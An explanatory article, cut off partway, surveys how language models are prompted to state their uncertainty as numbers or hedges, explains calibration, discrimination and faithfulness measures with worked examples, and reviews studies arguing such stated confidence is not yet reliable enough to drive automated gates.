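# Prompting language models to state their uncertainty, and why the answers cannot yet carry hard constraints

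## What it means for a model to report its uncertainty reliably

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents all run on such models. Their errors, such as a wrong date or an invented court ruling, appear in the same fluent prose as their correct answers. One remedy is to ask the model about its uncertainty by adding a line to the question such as "give the probability that your answer is correct" or "say so if you don't know". Researchers call this elicitation. It requires no retraining and no access to the model's inner workings, so anyone who can type a prompt can try it.

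Whether a model's stated uncertainty can be trusted is an empirical question, and researchers measure several different things under the name "reliability". The differences have become more important as more model output is used without a human reading it first. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a growing share goes straight to software agents, which act on it.

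### What a prompt can change

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, often with some randomness, appends it, and repeats the computation on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is then a product of these steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

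Here $x$ is the input, $y_t$ is the token at step $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything the model has produced before it.

A language model turns text into probabilities using a very large set of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of general-purpose AI, describes them as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. After training, the weights stay fixed, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes deployed models as "frozen".

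A prompt changes $x$ and leaves the weights alone, though it can still influence the output considerably. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, showed that a few worked examples in the prompt could greatly improve performance on a new task without updating the weights. But a prompt can only draw on what the model learned in training, and its effect lasts only while it remains in the input.

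When a model is asked how sure it is and replies "80%", it produces that number the same way it produced the answer, as a likely continuation of the text so far. Nothing in the procedure itself ties the number to the probability of the answer's own tokens, or to how often such answers are right. Training may have created a tie, perhaps a strong one, but only experiments can show whether it has. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), who tested stated confidence in 15 models in *Confidence Bench*, concede that the numbers they collected may partly reflect instruction-following or the framing of the prompt.

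### Three requests and two alternatives

The most direct method is to ask the model how confident it is. Its stated answer is usually called verbalised confidence. In the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, each four-choice question ends with an instruction to return a letter and a number from 0 to 100, with 25 standing for a blind guess. The model can also express its confidence in a phrase, and a word that marks doubt, such as "probably", is called a hedge.

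A prompt can instead tell the model to abstain, or decline to answer, when it is unsure. The user then gets a decision rather than a number, and cannot see or easily change whatever cut-off produced it.

Asking the model to reason before it answers is a less direct method, since the prompt need not mention uncertainty. The text the model writes before its final answer is called a chain of thought, and reasoning models are trained to produce one whether or not the prompt asks for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference reasoning makes with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A system that did not reason first answered "sugar cube" and explained with apparent confidence how each line fit. A reasoning system checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settled on the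 coffee bean. The hope is that writing out the alternatives will also make the model's final statement of confidence better founded.

There are two main ways to estimate a model's uncertainty without asking the model to state it. Software can read the token probabilities of the answer, but many commercial services do not expose them. It can also ask the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign of uncertainty, though this requires extra runs.

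Studies that compare these signals with verbalised confidence have reached opposite conclusions. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that which one performs better can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers are identical, so it makes sense to establish what the measures mean before looking at any results.

### Calibration, discrimination and faithfulness

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the standard example that, of 100 predictions each made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Calibration describes the whole batch and does not identify which 80 are correct.

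A confidence signal discriminates well if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, distinguish discrimination from calibration using the example of a model that assigns 0.6 confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

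Faithfulness is the match between a model's stated certainty and its own behaviour, whether or not its answers are correct. Yona and colleagues define a model's intrinsic uncertainty by its tendency to generate conflicting answers to the same question. A model that gives the same wrong birth year in 49 of 50 attempts and adds "I am certain" is therefore faithful. If the 50 answers are scattered over a dozen different years and each comes with "I am certain", the model is unfaithful, even when the year happens to be right.

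Yona and colleagues argue that faithfulness is the more attainable goal, because everything needed to check it is inside the model. They may well be right, but they also accept that a faithful model can still make "honest mistakes", where it is consistently confident and wrong. In those cases, a faithful signal gives no warning to software that has to stop wrong actions.

### The measures

Measuring calibration and discrimination requires, for each answer, a confidence $p_i$ between 0 and 1 and a verdict $y_i$ that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

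Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into $M$ groups, or bins, by confidence. Within each bin it takes the gap between the share of right answers and the average confidence, and then averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. A value of zero is perfect. The measure has two known weaknesses: its value depends on where the analyst draws the bins, and a model can reach zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which doesn't separate correct answers from wrong ones.

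The Brier score skips the bins and takes the mean squared distance between confidence and verdict:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. A model that always states 50% confidence scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes, while one that guesses blindly on four-choice questions and states 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so a single value does not show which of them a model has.

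AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with a tie counting as half a win. A coin flip scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.0. Halving every confidence leaves the AUROC unchanged because only the order matters.

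The last two measures, coverage and selective risk, describe how a gate performs. A gate is a software rule that permits, blocks or escalates a case according to a signal. The simplest gate passes an answer if its confidence reaches a threshold. Coverage is the share of answers that pass. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers, which *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes as the risk of a "silent" failure. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones at all, usually lowers selective risk.

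It is hard to tell from an AUROC how much coverage a gate will lose, and the loss can be large even when the AUROC looks respectable. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To bring the error rate down to 5%, the gate had to discard 52% of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at AUROCs of about 0.95 or higher.

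### Two models and one gate

Two imaginary models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Model A assigns 80% confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 95% to its 80 right answers and 90% to its 20 wrong ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.22 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.164 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Best available gate | Pass everything, with 20% errors, or pass nothing | Cut at 92%: pass 80 answers, with no errors |

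Model A's ECE is zero because its only bin has 80% confidence and 80% accuracy. Its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.160. Its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives correct and incorrect answers the same confidence, so every comparison between them is a tie.

For Model B, with each stated value as its own group, the ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.22. Ten equal bins give the same result if each bin includes its upper edge, as in the definition by Guo and colleagues, because 90% and 95% then fall in separate bins. With five bins, the two values would share a bin, and the ECE would drop to 0.14 without any change in the model. The Brier score is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.90² = 0.164, and every right answer has a higher stated confidence than every wrong one.

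Model A is perfect by ECE and Model B is poor, yet their Brier scores are nearly equal. *EpiCaR* (2026), a paper on confidence and reasoning, notes that the Brier score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Uncertainty here depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.160 for both models. The score adds a penalty for miscalibration and subtracts resolution, which measures how well a model's confidence separates better answers from worse. Both terms are zero for Model A, so its Brier score is 0.160. Model B's score is 0.164, because its miscalibration adds 0.164 and its resolution subtracts 0.160.

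Model A is useless as a gate because it gives all 100 answers the same confidence, so any threshold either passes them all or blocks them all. Relabelling cannot help, because every answer would still have the same number. Model B is easy to repair by treating 95% as "right" and 90% as "wrong". A model can therefore be well calibrated without being usable as a gate, or the reverse.

Model B's gate works only if the operator knows to set the threshold at 92%, and finding that threshold takes labelled examples. An operator who chose 85% because it sounded strict would let all 20 errors through. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mistake in a hypothetical software team, which automatically blocks code changes whenever a reviewing agent reports a bug with more than 85% confidence. After a month, the team finds that warnings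 given with 90% confidence are right only 55% of the time, and that dozens of sound changes have stalled.

Researchers disagree about whether calibration or ranking should take priority. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration, since it doesn't measure whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues argue, in effect, that ranking is enough for triage, where the more confident half of the cases run and the rest go to people. Ranking does seem to be enough for a gate, provided that someone fits the threshold to data. Calibration matters more when a person takes the number at face value. A model that scores well on one may still score poorly on the other. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the correlation between ECE and AUROC was generally low, and in places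 close to zero.

A confidence estimator can score well on both calibration and discrimination without distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each, and an estimator that based its confidence only on the question's difficulty. It reached an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, even though it gave all ten answers to a question the same confidence. Such an estimator can flag a hard question, but a gate that must judge a particular proposed action needs a confidence estimate that also depends on the action.

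### Advice and enforcement

A person who reads "80% sure" can treat it as advice: she can look the answer up, discount the figure because the model has been overconfident before, or ignore it because the matter is unimportant. A gate only compares the number with a threshold and then permits or blocks, so an error in the number becomes an error in what the system does. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish augmentation, where a human reviews the output before it takes effect, from automation, where the output is the final action. On their account, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable on its own. An enforcement-grade signal is reliable enough for a gate to act on without further judgement, with a known limit on how often it misses. A stated confidence can be much less reliable than that and still be useful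 as advice.

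## Asking for a number

A percentage is the easiest statement of uncertainty for a gate to use because there is no phrase to interpret. Researchers have tried at least six ways of asking for one. They differ in what the model has in its context when it produces the number, how many calls they require, and whether they work on a service that returns only text.

### Six ways to ask

The format that needs the least compute asks for the answer and the number in one reply: "Choose A, B, C or D, and give the chance from 0 to 100 that your choice is right." ConfidenceBench (ffrench-Constant and colleagues) uses this format. The model writes the letter first, so it generates the number with its answer already in context. Some replies will not parse, and the operator needs a rule for them. ConfidenceBench counts each one as a random answer with 25% confidence, because leaving them out would inflate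 the scores of models that refuse most often on hard questions.

An operator can wait until the model has answered and then ask in a new message, "How likely is it that the answer above is correct, from 0 to 100?" This takes another call, but the operator can ask the same question about an answer from another source. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 prepared answers, half of them deliberately false, and asked only for a confidence in each. The models tended to be overconfident about these answers too.

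In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had models give alternatives to their own answer: "Give your four best guesses, with the probability that each is correct." The hope is that writing down alternatives will make a model leave some probability for them.

When a question comes with a fixed list of options, the prompt can request the whole distribution: "Give the probability that each of A, B, C and D is correct." The operator can then see whether the model rated another option almost as likely as its top choice. The numbers may not add up to 1, so Michael and colleagues divide each by the total. If a model gives 0.80, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.05, the total is 1.25, and its confidence in the top choice becomes 0.80 / 1.25 = 0.64.

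Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used a prompt that never mentions a number. It shows the question and a proposed answer and ends, "Is this answer true? Yes or no." Software then reads the probabilities of the two possible next tokens:

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

If "Yes" has probability 0.60 and "No" has 0.15, the confidence is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. Papers often classify this method as verbalised confidence, but it needs access to token probabilities. With a service that returns only text, the nearest substitute is to ask the model for a percentage on the same claim.

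The most elaborate format tests whether the model would be just as sure of something else. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, start from the suspicion that a model which knows little about a topic will lean towards whatever claim the prompt puts in front of it. Such a model might give 60% to the claim that a certain actor was born in 1980 and, asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. Their method has four steps:

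1. The model answers the question.
2. The model generates distractors, which are rival answers to the same question.
3. Separate prompts ask about the answer and each distractor: "How likely is it that this claim is true?"
4. Software divides the confidence in the answer by the total confidence across all the claims.

Written out, with $v(c)$ for the confidence in claim $c$ and $c_0$ for the model's own answer, the corrected confidence is

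$$f(c_0) = \frac{v(c_0)}{\max\bigl(1,\; v(c_0) + \sum_{c} v(c)\,w(c)\bigr)}$$

The weight $w(c)$ comes from a small separate model that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The weight shrinks when a distractor repeats another distractor or doesn't really conflict with the answer. In the birth-year example, two years at 60% each add up to 1.2, so the answer's confidence becomes 50%. With four such years it would be 25%. Taking the maximum of the total and 1 leaves the original confidence unchanged if the distractors have little support. The full method then averages the resulting confidence with the share of repeated samples that agree with the answer.

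Asking about each claim in its own prompt is essential. If one prompt lists all the candidates, the model can make the numbers add up to 100 by arithmetic, which hides the inconsistency. The inconsistency is informative. On 1,000 trivia questions put to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, total confidence across ten claims tended to be higher when the model's answer was wrong.

### What newer models changed

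In one of the first attempts, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained a model to state its confidence. Tian and colleagues then prompted chat models that were already fine-tuned on human feedback, without training them further. Later in 2023, Xiong and colleagues compared a range of prompts and sampling schemes in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* and found that stated confidence was often too high, though more capable models did better. The standard summary became that models are overconfident when asked how sure they are.

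Models from 2024 and 2025 were still overconfident on average. In the preregistered study by Michael and colleagues, the 11 models stated 88% confidence in their favoured answers and were right on 79%. But while they were overconfident on hard logic puzzles from a law school admission test, they were underconfident on easier science and reading questions. Psychologists call the same pattern in people the hard-easy effect. It arises when confidence falls as questions get harder, but by less than accuracy does.

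To isolate difficulty, the same researchers built a test called LifeEval. Each prompt gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability, so the comparison doesn't depend on a grader. For guesses within one year, the hardest setting, the models stated 34.2% on average, against a true probability of 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, against 92.0%.

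Reasoning models did far better on this test. The correlation between stated and true probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the six chat models. The reasoning models also rounded less, with multiples of 5% making up 61% of their numbers, compared with 91% for the chat models. LifeEval probably shows reasoning models at their best because, unusually, a model can compute the answer if it remembers the tables.

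ConfidenceBench, published in July 2026, covers newer systems and harder cases. Its 200 questions fall into four groups of 50:

- spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over;
- calculations in which one slip gives a plausible wrong answer;
- exact words from well-known books;
- facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of one kiosk in Madrid on one day.

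The first author wrote the questions by hand and keeps them private so they cannot leak into training data. Each of the 15 models answered every question three times.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best Brier score, 0.103, and a human tester scored 0.105. The tester was one volunteer with internet access and a minute per question, so that score is not evidence about people in general. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and admitting it.

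That baseline is a little misleading, however, because the models also differ in accuracy. It seems more informative to compare each model's score with what it would have scored by stating its own overall accuracy every time. If a model answers a share $a$ of the questions correctly, that score is $a(1-a)$. The last column below gives this score, calculated from the published accuracies.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score from always stating its accuracy |
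|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Of the two leaders, Opus 4.6 gained about 0.08 from varying its confidence, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained only 0.04 and made up the difference with higher accuracy. The human tester gained the most. Opus 4.1 scored worse than the guessing baseline, but its confidence numbers were clearly informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro's numbers did no better than stating the same confidence every time. Flash-Lite's did worse than that, because they were almost all near 25% or above 80% and had little relation to whether its answers were right.

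The full results show progress between releases. Successive Opus releases scored 0.191, 0.149 and 0.103, and the smaller Sonnet models improved from 0.251 to 0.145. Within each release, the larger model scored better than the smaller one. More reasoning effort also helped, but unevenly. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort and scored 0.121 at high effort, though the difference between the standard and high effort scores is well within the variation between runs. Two smaller models, GPT-5 Mini and Nano, did better than GPT-5 at low effort. One of the newest models, Flash-Lite, scored worst of the 15.

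The models mostly stated 25% on the unknowable questions, as the prompt invites a guesser to do, but they were right far more than a quarter of the time. For someone who wants to avoid false assurance, this underconfidence is better than overconfidence. It also suggests that "25" sometimes stood for "I don't know" rather than an estimate.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by subject experts, measures root-mean-square calibration error. This resembles ECE but squares the gaps before averaging them, so large gaps count for more. When the test appeared in 2025, most models had errors above 70%. In Scale AI's table of February 2026, the leading models had errors between 46% and 50%. Accuracy also rose over the same period, which can lower the error by itself. A model that states 90% confidence on every question cuts its error from 80 points to 50 by going from 10% right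 to 40% right, even if it gets no better at predicting which answers are wrong.

### Stated numbers against other signals

An operator who could read token probabilities or ask the same question repeatedly needs to know whether the model's stated number is any better than those methods. Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared the methods on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions meant to be hard for leading models. The sampling method drew ten answers, and the distractor methods used five samples and five distractors.

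| Method | Needs token probabilities? | GPT-4.1: ECE | GPT-4.1: AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash: ECE | Gemini 2.5 Flash: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this answer true?" | Yes | 0.547 | 0.644 | 0.409 | 0.617 |
| Several candidates, a probability each | No | 0.338 | 0.632 | 0.535 | 0.566 |
| Probability of the answer's own tokens | Yes | 0.263 | 0.800 | 0.098 | 0.773 |
| Repeated sampling | No | 0.220 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.748 |
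| Distractors, text only | No | 0.161 | 0.605 | 0.079 | 0.697 |
| Distractors with token probabilities | Yes | 0.089 | 0.786 | 0.088 | 0.762 |

Distractors greatly improve the calibration of the stated number, but the text-only version, the one anybody can run through a chat service, ranked GPT-4.1's answers much less well than plain repeated sampling, with an AUROC of 0.605 against 0.750. Half of its score comes from repeated sampling by design, so the stated numbers seem to have weakened a better signal. The distractor method is an improvement for a person who reads the percentage, but for a gate on factual answers from GPT-4.1, asking the question ten times would be a better use of the same budget.

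The probability of the answer's own tokens ranked best on both models, but it works only for short answers with one natural wording.

On the easier TriviaQA questions, the distractor method improved both calibration and the separation of true answers from false ones. With Qwen3-8B, it cut the ECE of "is this answer true?" from 0.240 to 0.097 and raised the AUROC from 0.817 to 0.879. Repeated sampling didn't match it even with 100 samples. So many answers had plain yes-or-no confidence at the very top of the scale that even the strictest threshold that accepted any answers let through about 24% of the false ones, which is a serious defect for a gate.

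Michael and colleagues also compared stated confidence with token probabilities on GPT-4o and two Llama models, and found that the stated numbers were similarly or slightly better calibrated. They warn against reading much into this because the models reasoned in writing before they answered. Once the reasoning contains "so the answer must be C", the token C is almost certain to follow, even if the earlier reasoning expressed doubts.

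The best evidence for stated confidence in newer models comes from a different task, in which the model judges an existing text. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) asked models questions such as whether a summary was faithful to its source, and had them answer true or false with a confidence from 0 to 100. Hsiao's method supplements an ordinary scoring guide with a warning that the judge has been overconfident in the past and a short debate in which the model argues for "true", argues for "false", and then decides.

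Across nine fact-checking tasks with 300 examples each, the recipe lowered calibration error for all ten models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0.091 to 0.033. Nearly all of the improvement came from the warning, and the debate alone barely changed calibration. Accuracy, weighting true and false cases equally, fell by an average of 1.8 points for older models and rose by 0.7 for the newer group. The large effect of a single warning sentence is encouraging for anyone writing a prompt, but it is also a sign of how much the number depends on wording.

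Hsiao then compared the stated scores with scores computed from token probabilities, this time against expert ratings of summaries. On criteria that experts disagree about, token probabilities were more reliable for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while stated confidence was more reliable for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Older advice to prefer token probabilities may therefore be out of date, at least for this kind of work.

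It would be useful if asking a model for a number worked, because the alternative, reading its token probabilities, is becoming less available. Claude models have never returned them, Google withdrew them from Gemini with version 3.0 Pro, and recent GPT models return them only in some configurations.

The finding has limits, though. The comparison was possible only for the GPT family, and the newer models were not better calibrated. Under the full recipe, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 had errors of 0.076 and 0.091, compared with 0.041 for GPT-4o. Hsiao also deliberately left out tasks with checkable answers, such as code, mathematics and much of what agents do. The finding may therefore not apply to agents, because a judge's confidence that a summary reads well is quite different from an agent's confidence that its next action is correct.

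### One model family, several tasks

Each of these studies averages over questions of roughly one kind, but a deployed model moves between tasks. Three studies from 2026 happen to include the same model family, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Sol looks almost perfectly calibrated on one task. In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 19 models 198 face portraits, one at a time. A third were photographs and the rest were AI versions of the same people. After four labelled examples, each model had to answer "real" or "AI" and give a confidence and a one-sentence reason. Sol was right on 92.8% of portraits, with real and AI images given equal weight, and its average confidence was 0.1 percentage points higher. Its Brier score was 0.073.

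This was a sharp change from the 14 models that the same team had tested in June, about four weeks earlier. Most of those were overconfident, by up to 29 points, and few gave noticeably higher confidence when they were right. Sol's confidence averaged 8.5 points higher on correct answers than on wrong ones. That is progress, but its confidence on wrong answers still averaged about 85%. The models' written reasons didn't help, since almost none of the 3,738 expressed any doubt.

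Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested models as agents. Each received a folder of invented financial documents, tools for searching them, and 41 questions that required linking two to five facts. The folder held only the documents with the answer in the clean condition, and everything, including the noise, in the buried condition. Three runs gave 123 answers per condition.

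In the clean condition, Sol's confidence was at least 90% for every answer and averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. Burying the evidence reduced accuracy to 78.9%, while confidence barely changed. It fell below 90% on only five answers, four of which were wrong, so a gate set at 90% would have caught 4 of the 26 errors.

A simpler signal, whether the agent had run out of searches, did much better. In 25 of the buried runs, Sol had used up its search budget and had to answer with what it had found, and 14 of those answers were wrong. Software can record this without asking the model anything. Flagging these runs would have caught more than half of the errors, but it would also have flagged 11 correct answers.

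Anthropic's Fable 5 behaved differently from Sol. In the clean condition, its stated confidence averaged 94.5% on the answers in its top band, and 94.8% of them were right. When the evidence was buried, Fable 5 was overconfident too, with an average stated confidence of 93.5% and an accuracy of 88.9%.

Sánchez documents that the grader in this audit rejected some correct answers because they wrote a date or an amount in an unexpected form, and that two of the 41 questions were faulty. Sol's true gap is therefore probably smaller than 16 points. Across all six models in the audit, 72% of the answers graded wrong in the buried condition came with a confidence of 80% or more. Under a provisional regrading, the share drops to about half.

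The hardest task was research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked Sol Ultra to pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state its chance for each before trying. An audit removed problems that someone had already solved or that had no clear answer, leaving 87. The model had put its chance of settling these at 61.7% on average, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% for every problem.

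The model's stated probabilities were better as a ranking of the problems (AUROC 0.714) than as estimates of its chance of solving them. It solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more and five of the other 70. A mathematician with a limited budget would do well to start with the highest-rated problems. However, these figures rest on only nine successes, and several of those were closely linked problems solved by the same argument.

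| Task | Cases | Mean stated confidence | Right or solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real or AI-made portraits | 198 | 92.9% | 92.8% |
| Reading values off charts | 102 | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Document questions, clean folder | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| Document questions, buried evidence | 123 | 97.7% | 78.9% |
| Open conjectures (Sol Ultra) | 87 | 61.7% | 10.3% |

The chart-reading figures come from a simpler quiz in the audit by Sánchez. The rows are not a controlled comparison, because the prompts, tools and scoring all differ, and the conjecture study collected forecasts before the attempt rather than confidence in a finished answer. But an operator who moves a model from one job to another also changes all of these things.

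Suppose an operator tests Sol on the charts, finds that it states about 98% confidence and is right about 97% of the time, and sets a confidence threshold of 90%. On the document questions with the clean folder, that threshold passes all 123 answers, including 21 that the audit scored as wrong. On the conjectures, it passes one of 87 problems, and the model failed to solve that one. Lowering the threshold to 80% changes nothing for the documents but passes nine of the conjectures, three of which the model solved.

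The two failures need different repairs. The confidence numbers for the conjectures are far too high, but they rise roughly with accuracy, so someone with enough labelled results could map "80%" to something like one chance in three. The published bands show hardly any such pattern for the documents. Every stated confidence in the clean condition falls between 90% and 100%, so a new threshold would help only if small differences within that band separated right answers from wrong ones.

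The hard-easy effect also makes the direction of the error fairly predictable. If confidence falls more slowly than accuracy as tasks get harder, a threshold that an operator fits on easy cases will let through too many errors on hard ones. This is a problem for a gate that depends on stated confidence, because people tend to test a system on manageable examples before they trust it with difficult work.

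Even when the task stays the same, a change in the mix of inputs can make a confidence threshold unreliable. The detection rates that Kim and colleagues report imply that Sol recognised about 98.5% of the real photographs but only 87.1% of the AI portraits. Its near-perfect calibration is an average that weights the two groups equally. If almost every portrait were AI-made, accuracy would drop to about 87%, and the same model with the same prompt would be overconfident by several points unless its confidence fell to match.

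## Asking for doubt in words

People seldom ask a chatbot to give its confidence as a percentage, and any warning in its answer is usually a phrase such as "I think" or "it may have been". Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* that hedges are natural and take little computation, since they need neither token probabilities nor repeated runs. A hedge can also apply to just one part of a reply. "She was a Spanish painter, probably born in 1931" expresses doubt about the year but not the nationality, while a single percentage would have to cover both.

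"Probably" has no fixed numerical value. One reader may take it to mean 60% and another 85%, so someone has to map such words to probabilities before a software gate can use them.

### From words to probabilities

Earlier studies checked their mappings against a survey of how people interpret 18 phrases, such as "almost certain" and "about even". To cover a wider range, Tao and colleagues had four chatbots write answers to 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence, drew 10,000 of the resulting expressions, and paid online workers to score how confident each one sounded from 0 to 100.

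Each expression got five scores, 50,000 in all, but the team kept only 12,762. It discarded scores more than one standard deviation from the average that its most careful workers had given at the same confidence level. Some of the discarded scores were plainly careless, such as a 100 for a sentence that declined to answer, but removing three quarters of the scores probably also removed some honest disagreement. The final test set has 1,622 expressions, each with at least three remaining scores.

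The researchers then trained a small language model to predict the human score from the sentence. Its typical error on the test set was about 7 points, compared with about 13.5 for GPT-5 when prompted for the score directly. The small model also costs almost nothing to run. But the filter had already removed the most outlying scores, so an individual reader could easily differ from the mapping by more than 7 points.

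With the mapping in place, hedges can compete with other signals. These are the results for GPT-5 Mini on three sets of factual questions:

| Signal | SimpleQA: ECE | SimpleQA: AUROC | NQ-Open: ECE | NQ-Open: AUROC | PopQA: ECE | PopQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, no instruction | 0.484 | 0.759 | 0.254 | 0.543 | 0.292 | 0.567 |
| Wording, with an instruction to hedge when unsure | 0.342 | 0.808 | 0.211 | 0.602 | 0.231 | 0.665 |
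| Stated number | 0.289 | 0.808 | 0.322 | 0.739 | 0.327 | 0.791 |
| Agreement in meaning among repeated answers | 0.260 | 0.726 | 0.133 | 0.708 | 0.112 | 0.808 |

The instruction to hedge improved every figure. On NQ-Open and PopQA, the hedges were better calibrated than the stated numbers but much worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. A larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, showed the same pattern on those two sets, though with smaller gaps in ranking. Asking for a number is therefore better for a gate whose threshold has been fitted to data.

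On SimpleQA, where GPT-5 Mini gets only about 20% of the questions right, its hedges ranked answers as well as its numerical confidence did. But Tao and colleagues count a refusal as zero confidence when they compute AUROC, so some of the 0.808 AUROC may come from the model declining to answer rather than from its choice of hedge.

### Comparing the wording with repeated answers

Tao and colleagues judged the wording by whether the answers were correct. Faithfulness compares it with the model's own consistency instead. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measure this in five steps:

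1. The model answers a question.
2. A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, splits the answer into separate claims and scores how decisively the wording presents each one, from 0 to 1.
3. The first model produces 20 more answers to the same question.
4. Gemini judges whether each new answer supports the claim. Support counts as 1, contradiction as 0 and no bearing as 0.5. The average is the model's internal confidence in the claim.
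5. Software takes the gap between decisiveness and internal confidence, averages it over the claims and subtracts the result from 1.

For a response $R$ with claims $A_1, \dots, A_N$, the score is

$$F(R) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A_n) - \mathrm{conf}(A_n)\bigr|$$

Suppose all 20 repeats agree that the painter was Spanish, but eight support 1931, ten give another year and two give none. Internal confidence is 1 for the nationality and (8 + 1) / 20 = 0.45 for the year. If Gemini scores the plain statement at 1 and "probably" at 0.7, the gaps are 0 and 0.25, and the response scores 0.875. Without "probably", the second gap grows to 0.55 and the score falls to 0.725.

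The decisiveness scores only roughly match human judgement. Their correlation with human ratings was 0.68 on 800 texts.

A plain average over all responses would flatter a model that always sounds certain and mostly gets questions it answers consistently. Liu and colleagues therefore sort responses into ten groups by internal confidence and give each group equal weight. They call the result cMFG, for conditional mean faithfulness generation. If internal confidence covers the whole range from 0 to 1, a model that writes every claim with the same decisiveness $d$ has an expected score of

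$$\mathrm{cMFG}(d) = 1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}$$

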